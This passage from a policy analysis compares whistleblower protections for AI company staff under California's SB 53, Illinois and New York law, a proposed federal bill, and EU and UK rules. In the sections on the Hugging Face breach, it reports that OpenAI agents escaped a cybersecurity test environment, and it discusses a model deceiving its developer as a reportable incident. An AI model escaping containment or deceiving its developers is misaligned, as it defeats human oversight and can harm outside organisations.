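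Another of Kim's allegations would fit SB 53 more easily. He says that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. If a frontier developer now made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk from a model, any employee could report it as a violation of the law.

### Ryan Beiermeister and ChatGPT's "adult mode"

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI said it fired her because she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false" in a statement to the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly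 Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) presents her dismissal as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing insiders. It notes that she had also raised child-safety concerns and that OpenAI denied any connection. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A dismissal within weeks of an objection is suspicious, but an unrelated complaint could have happened to come at the same time.

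Whatever OpenAI's motive was, her concerns are very unlikely to have met SB 53's terms. Sexual content that reaches children could seriously harm many of them, but not in a single incident of the size and kind the Act requires. It's also unclear whether she was a covered employee. A head of product policy might well write rules on dangerous uses such as weapons, which would make her responsible for some of the relevant risks, but her title alone doesn't show that she did.

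Section 1102.5 would have protected her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the feature would break a law, such as one protecting children online, and had said so to a superior. If she only thought it was a bad idea, neither section applied. OpenAI's policy at the time would probably have treated her objection as a disagreement about a business decision. The revised policy of 12 January added the broader category for AI safety concerns, but it may have come a few days too late to cover her.

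### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had worked at the two companies for a total of three years, with only the last four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity to leave Anthropic*. Fortune's headline incorrectly lists all three years as time at Anthropic.

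Coxon took his concerns to the public, which SB 53 does not protect. He also might not have had a protected report to make. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, so he alleged no violation. He worried that growing pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps in overseeing their models. The scale of that danger is far above the Act's threshold, but § 1107.1 applies when a developer's activities "pose" a specific danger, and a company would argue that a forecast about future models is too general.

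A protected route might not have served him better. He wanted AI companies to coordinate and perhaps pause work on making their models more capable. A confidential report to the Attorney General could not have achieved that, whereas his posts started a public argument within a day.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger is more likely than Coxon to be a covered employee, but SB 53 would not expressly protect his public reply either. He posted it under his own name, which suggests that at least some senior staff at Anthropic feel able to criticise the company. This is weaker evidence about junior staff, who are easier to replace.

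Unlike Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked equity he had already earned at OpenAI, Coxon gave up shares he would have earned by staying at Anthropic, where staff must stay six months before any shares vest. A ban on retaliation could not have preserved those shares, because he chose to leave.

### Did anyone warn OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach?

It is unclear whether any employee warned OpenAI about the test environment before the company's agents escaped from it in July 2026, or complained about its response afterwards. California claimed in its November lawsuit that OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up. Employees may have supplied some of the evidence for that claim, but it could also rest on the exit agreements of 2024.

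Four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies the same month. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the breach until days after it happened, and that companies later investigated thousands of other attacks and losses of control. No employee is a plaintiff, and the complaint's opening account of the incidents cites press reports.

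Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the breach and told a government body, and conclude that her protection would be unclear. In California, she would have had a strong claim to protection if she was a covered employee and had good reason to think that escaped agents could shut down hospitals, even though the real attack is not known to have killed anyone. If she had expected only a break-in at another technology company, she would not have met the threshold. She could still have reported a violation if OpenAI had promised secure test environments in its published framework and not provided them.

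After the breach, an employee might have suspected that OpenAI had failed to notify the Office of Emergency Services in time. Whether the company had to notify the office is debatable. Without deaths or injuries, the most plausible category of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer, which excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied. An employee could answer that the test was meant to provoke hacking inside the environment, not an escape from it. The employee would be protected under § 1102.5 if her reading was reasonable, even if a court later preferred OpenAI's.

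### How often do staff use the internal channels?

Company figures would be the best evidence of how much employees use internal channels, but no major AI developer is known to publish them regularly. AIWI notes that Anthropic informally gave some information about use of its system in a review of its Responsible Scaling Policy with METR, but AIWI gives no numbers from that review. AIWI was writing in December 2025, so the information must predate SB 53 taking effect.

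AIWI wants companies to track, among other statistics, the share of reports that are anonymous, which it treats as a sign of trust. If 18 of 20 reporters withheld their names one year and eight of 20 did so the next, staff may have become less afraid. But the share might also fall because the employer had learned to guess who wrote the reports and staff saw little point in withholding their names.

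There is also one first-hand account of Anthropic's channel, from a 2024 online discussion, though it describes an older version of the system. An Anthropic employee went through the steps of reporting a breach of the scaling policy. The employee couldn't remember the name of the internal link and found it by searching a list. It led to a two-page policy and an outside reporting platform, which staff could also open from a personal device or after leaving the company. The platform would issue a random password for exchanging messages with investigators. The employee stopped at the empty text box to avoid filing a nuisance report, and added alternative names for the link so others could find it more easily.

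The employee also said that in practice they would raise the concern in a company chat channel, and that colleagues occasionally did this with minor questions. If this is still common, a count of formal reports would miss many of the concerns that staff raise. It would especially miss concerns from people who trust their colleagues enough to use the chat, since they have less need of the anonymous platform. The employee acknowledged that if only one person could have written a report, Anthropic could do little for them beyond promising not to retaliate.

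### Do staff know about the channels and trust them?

AIWI says many employees don't learn that their company has a whistleblowing system until it is too late, though it gives no figure. Its survey evidence is consistent with this claim, but people who distrust their employers may be more likely to answer a survey from an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

A more useful survey would ask a random sample of covered employees at each large developer whether they had received the notice SB 53 requires, whether they could find the anonymous channel without help, and whether they would use it to report their own manager. The first two answers would also show whether the developer was meeting its legal duties. Many staff may not be able to answer because they don't know whether they are covered employees.

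### What the SEC's figures can and can't show

According to AIWI, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, and 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. AIWI doesn't date the second figure or explain how the SEC counted retaliation.

It would be a mistake to read the second figure as a 95% chance of retaliation. It describes what people who suffered retaliation had done beforehand. The risk of reporting internally is the share of internal reporters who suffer retaliation, and to calculate it we would also need to know how common retaliation is overall. Call that overall rate *r*. If 75% of all whistleblowers report internally first, the risk for them is:

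0.95 × *r* ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.27 × *r*

AIWI's figures are compatible with companies retaliating against either 2% or 30% of whistleblowers. The risk for internal reporters would be about 2.5% in the first case and 38% in the second.

The calculation also assumes that the 75% figure holds for unsuccessful whistleblowers. If the share among all whistleblowers were 95%, the same as among those who suffered retaliation, reporting internally would be no riskier than going straight to the SEC.

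The SEC's records also probably overrepresent internal reports that went badly, because employees whose managers ignore or demote them have more reason to contact a regulator than employees whose managers thank them and fix the problem. However, the records also omit people who suffered retaliation and left without contacting the agency.

AIWI expects the share who report internally first to be at least as high in AI, because regulators know so much less than insiders. This seems right, especially since SB 53 offers no reward, whereas the SEC can pay successful whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* argues that people will need a way to recover their losses if we want them to speak up. An AI employee who goes to the state has less to gain than an employee who reports securities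 fraud, so the safety of the internal channel matters more.

### Why the silence is hard to interpret

SB 53 could be working well without the public seeing any sign of it. Suppose five large developers each have 40 covered employees, and 2% of them discover and report a serious danger or violation in a year, for a total of four reports. The companies might resolve three internally, and the fourth might go to the Attorney General, whose copy is exempt from California's public records law.

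The public may learn little about even a well-known whistleblower case. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts became public because the whistleblowers' letter reached the press, and its outcome is still unknown more than two years later.

But the silence could equally mean that the law isn't working. Employees may not know about the channel, may doubt that they are covered, or may expect to be identified. They may also see no point in reporting, given the Institute for Law & AI's doubts about what the state could do with a report.

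The lack of retaliation suits is slightly more informative, because a suit against a famous AI company tends to attract attention, as Kim's did. But it is still early. Kim sued almost nine months after xAI fired him, and an employee who lost her job in April 2026 and took as long would sue in January 2027. Other claims may go to private arbitration or be settled confidentially before they are filed.

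### What the Attorney General must report from 2027

The first official figures should come from the Attorney General. From 1 January 2027, the Act requires the Attorney General to send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. The Act doesn't separately require the Attorney General to publish the annual report, although reports to the legislature are normally public.

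The Attorney General's first report may come after 1 January 2027. Under the Act, the Attorney General's duty to report only begins on that date, while the Department of Technology must make its recommendations "on or before" it.

The report will cover only part of what employees do under the law:

- It counts reports that the Attorney General has *reviewed*, so one that arrived in December and is still waiting could be missing.
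- It covers reports from covered employees under the new chapter. The Act does not require it to include an ordinary employee's report of a violation under § 1102.5.
- It need not include reports to federal authorities or through a company's internal channel.
- It must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

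If there are few reports, the confidentiality rule could keep much of their content from being published. For example, if the Attorney General received only one report in 2026, about biological weapons testing, publishing its subject might let the company work out who wrote it. The Attorney General might therefore publish only the number of reports.

Even reporting only a total would require officials to decide which callers to the general whistleblower hotline were covered employees. Ganz and Koch argue that much depends on how the state interprets SB 53, and the report could give an early sign of that interpretation. If officials counted an engineer who trains models, for example, that would suggest the state reads the definition of "covered employee" broadly, although a court could still disagree.

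The Office of Emergency Services must begin a similar annual report on critical safety incidents at the same time, and readers could compare the two. If the office reviewed 12 incidents and the Attorney General reviewed no employee reports, companies might be disclosing their problems promptly, leaving staff with little to add. Several employee reports in a year when companies disclosed no incidents would be more worrying. Those reports might concern dangers that hadn't yet caused an incident, but companies could also be hiding incidents from the state.

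## Which other laws protect the people SB 53 leaves out?

SB 53 does not protect a self-employed contractor who tests models in San Francisco, and it probably does not protect an employee whose contract falls under the law of New York, France or England. Suppose their company has broken no law, but each of them discovers that its new model gives expert-level help with making a toxic gas. They believe someone could use it to kill or seriously injure about 20 people. SB 53 would not protect even a covered employee in California who gave this warning, because it requires a risk to more than 50 people.

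### The employee in New York

New York's general whistleblower law, § 740 of the state's Labor Law, protects employees in every industry who warn about conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the conduct is legal. It has no casualty threshold. Since 2022 it has also covered former employees and self-employed people who do work for the business, so a contractor testing a model in Brooklyn has a protection that one in San Francisco lacks.

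The New York employee can warn a supervisor or a public body, such as a regulator, the police or a legislature. She must make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger to the public. SB 53 lets covered employees go straight to the Attorney General.

New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It probably adds little direct protection for whistleblowers. METR describes it as similar to SB 53, with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, but mentions no whistleblower rule specific to New York. Employees there may have no legal right to an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

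The Act will still give employees more violations to report. For example, developers will have 72 hours to notify the state's Department of Financial Services of a critical safety incident, and § 740 will protect an employee who reports that her company missed the deadline.

### How Illinois copied SB 53

Illinois has adopted SB 53's whistleblower rules almost word for word in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. From 1 January 2027, § 20 of the Act will require large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates, and to report quarterly to officers and directors.

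Section 20 gives less protection to warnings about danger than Illinois's existing Whistleblower Act, which covers any employee with a good-faith belief that the employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. An employee in Chicago could already use that act to report the toxic gas problem to a supervisor or a government agency. Section 20 covers only safety staff, requires reasonable cause instead of good faith, and uses California's 50-person threshold. State laws mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is an exception, as is New York, the one Sayidali and colleagues name.

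SB 315 differs from California's law in several other ways:

- Covered employees can report a danger to the state's emergency management agency, which also receives the companies' incident reports. California leaves its equivalent office off the list.
- The Act adds a clause to the Whistleblower Act protecting employees who disclose a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The clause doesn't specify who may receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it may protect someone who goes to the press. It should also cover a violation reported through an anonymous channel run by an outside firm, which is uncertain in California.
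- SB 315 creates no right to sue and has no rules on the burden of proof or injunctions. An employee punished for a report would have to sue under other law, such as the Whistleblower Act.
- From 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the duties in § 10, such as publishing and following a safety framework, and not the anonymous channel in § 20.

The Act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts covered employees' reports "made under Section 30" from the state's public records law, but employees make those reports under § 20, and § 30 concerns something else. A court would probably correct the reference, or another exemption might apply. Until that is settled, an employee can't be certain that the law exempts her report to the Attorney General from disclosure.

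Another part of SB 315 could help employees in California. Starting in 2027, large frontier developers that operate in Illinois must file a disclosure statement, and the state must publish a list of those that have filed. The two states define a large frontier developer in almost the same way, so a California employee who finds her company on the list will have good evidence that California also requires it to run an anonymous channel.

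### What a federal law would do for the contractor

The contractor in San Francisco has no state law like New York's, and federal law helps only in narrow cases. Bloomberg Government notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended that protection to employees of those companies' contractors. This could help an employee of a testing firm who reports a developer for deceiving its shareholders, but not a self-employed tester who reports only a danger.

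The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect some of the people SB 53 leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and it isn't limited to frontier developers. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to act.

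The bill protects reports of a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, or a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The table shows how the bill and SB 53 apply to the contractor's evidence about the toxic gas.

| | SB 53, § 1107.1 | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover her? | No, because she is not an employee | Yes, if the developer pays her |
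| Is the harm large enough? | No: about 20 people, when the law requires more than 50 | There is no minimum number, but the danger must be "substantial" |
| Does it cover this kind of danger? | Yes: expert-level help with a chemical weapon | Yes: any substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security |
| Does the company's response matter? | No | Yes: it must have failed to respond appropriately |
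| Is her warning protected? | No, and a covered employee's would not be either | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the company failed to respond appropriately |

The federal standard is not always broader than SB 53's, because it may give more weight to how likely the harm is, and SB 53 sets no minimum probability. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees. A federal appeals court interpreting it in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

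Suppose the toxic gas attack has a 50% chance of happening, so the expected number of victims is 10. A one-in-100,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people also has 10 expected victims. SB 53 excludes the attack because it would have too few victims, but might cover the epidemic. A federal court would probably accept the danger of the attack, but might call the danger of the epidemic speculative.

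### The dispute over "appropriately respond"

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase about a company failing to respond appropriately. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase, that interpreting it would take years of litigation, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. They also object that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the company's failure.

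That last objection is a little overstated, since the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* that the conduct amounts to a violation. The contractor would not have to prove that the company's response was inadequate. But if she tells her supervisor about the problem the day she finds it, the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond, so she has no failure to report. The bill might then protect a complaint she makes a month later but not her first warning. Deleting the phrase would solve this.

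Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps that matter for AI staff:

- **Outside evaluators:** The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker. Evaluation organisations often test models under unpaid partnerships, so a developer could shut out an evaluator without being her employer under the bill.
- **State law:** A breach of SB 53 does not violate federal law. If the contractor learned that a company had skipped a test promised in its framework, she would have to show a danger as well.
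- **Visas:** The bill does not specifically address threats to a worker's immigration status, although losing a job can also mean having to leave the country.
- **Penalties:** The bill includes no fine. They propose up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, which for a company earning $5 billion would be $50 million, or 5,000 times California's maximum of $10,000.

They also ask for court orders that protect a whistleblower before her case ends. The bill already provides some of this protection, because it uses the complaint procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which lets the Labor Department order reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause to believe the employer retaliated.

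If she won, she would receive double her lost pay with interest, compensatory damages, and legal fees. She could take her case to a federal jury if the Labor Department had not decided it within 180 days. The bill would also stop her company from forcing her into arbitration, an issue SB 53 doesn't address.

### Arguments for a broader standard

LawAI thinks the most important part of the bill is its protection for people who report dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used this standard for decades and that it suits AI because the risks are so uncertain. Senator Chris Coons, who co-sponsored the bill, says technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators do (Office of Senator Coons, 2025).

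The trade groups object that SB 53's wording about danger is too subjective. The federal bill uses the same words, so the objection applies to both and is no reason to prefer California's version.

A more serious problem is the number of cases the federal bill could generate. It covers almost any employer that uses AI, so a nurse could report an unreliable diagnostic system and a warehouse worker could report a dangerous robot. Both warnings may deserve protection, but the Labor Department would have to judge many more kinds of technical claims than California courts do under SB 53. Congress could limit the bill to frontier developers without adding a casualty threshold.

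### Where the federal bill stands

Congress has not passed S. 1792. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The amendment is not known to have become law. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

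The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Half of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control doesn't have to prevent a new version.

A separate House proposal would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

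### The employee in Paris

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, which France has written into its own law, covers the employee in Paris. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, including breaches of the EU's AI Act, which Article 87 of that Act adds. The Directive doesn't protect a report of a danger that involves no such breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that knows about the toxic gas problem and does nothing may be breaking the law. French law also protects reports of a threat to the public interest.

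METR notes that the EU's safety duties generally start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the California threshold. These duties also cover harmful manipulation, which isn't on SB 53's list of dangers.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects many more people than SB 53 does. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* lists suppliers, shareholders, board members, unpaid advisers, evaluation providers and people who help a whistleblower as protected. The Directive would therefore cover a self-employed tester in Paris. It also requires companies with at least 50 workers to run an internal reporting channel, whatever their revenue.

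The Paris employee also has less to prove if her employer punishes her. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other reasons. In California she would first have to prove that her report contributed to the punishment.

The European AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it can act on a report that reveals a breach.

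The contractor in San Francisco could also send her evidence to the AI Office, but the Directive would probably not protect her from losing her contract. According to METR, the Directive protects people whose employment contracts fall under EU law. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have committed to promoting a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against employees who report systemic risks to the authorities. This commitment might help their American employees, but a contractor would find it harder to rely on.

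### The employee in London

A developer's London staff rely on the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996. The Directive doesn't cover them, even if the developer sells models in the EU, because the United Kingdom has left the EU. The Act protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting the danger is in the public interest. It has no casualty threshold and doesn't require a violation, so it would cover the toxic gas warning. It also covers agency workers and some contractors.

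The London employee is safest reporting to her employer or to a regulator the UK government has designated for the subject. British law protects disclosures to other recipients only under stricter conditions, which would probably apply to a report to the European AI Office because it is not a British regulator.

### Proposals to change SB 53 itself

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity. The request followed the July breach of Hugging Face, which had not triggered the law's disclosure rules. The reported proposals do not mention whistleblowers.

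They could still help employees indirectly. If California required developers to monitor models during training, § 1102.5 would protect an engineer who reported her company for switching off the monitoring, even if she was not a covered employee, but it would not protect the contractor.

The direct solution is to protect contractors, as Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November. California's earlier working group had also considered this, but warned that developers might then need extra reporting channels and legal procedures.

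The AI Whistleblower Initiative replies that most of the companies concerned already comply with the broader EU rules, and that these have not produced an overwhelming number of reports. It cites a 2021 survey by EQS, which found that companies were highly satisfied with expanded channels, but this is weak evidence because EQS sells whistleblowing software. More convincingly, OpenAI already lets contractors use its anonymous line, which suggests that opening a channel to them isn't very difficult for a large developer.

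The greater burden on developers is legal. Companies hire contractors partly because they can end the arrangement easily, and under a ban on retaliation, a developer might have to justify ending a contract soon after the contractor gave a warning. But without a ban, a contractor can lose her work for reporting the same evidence that the law protects an employee for reporting.
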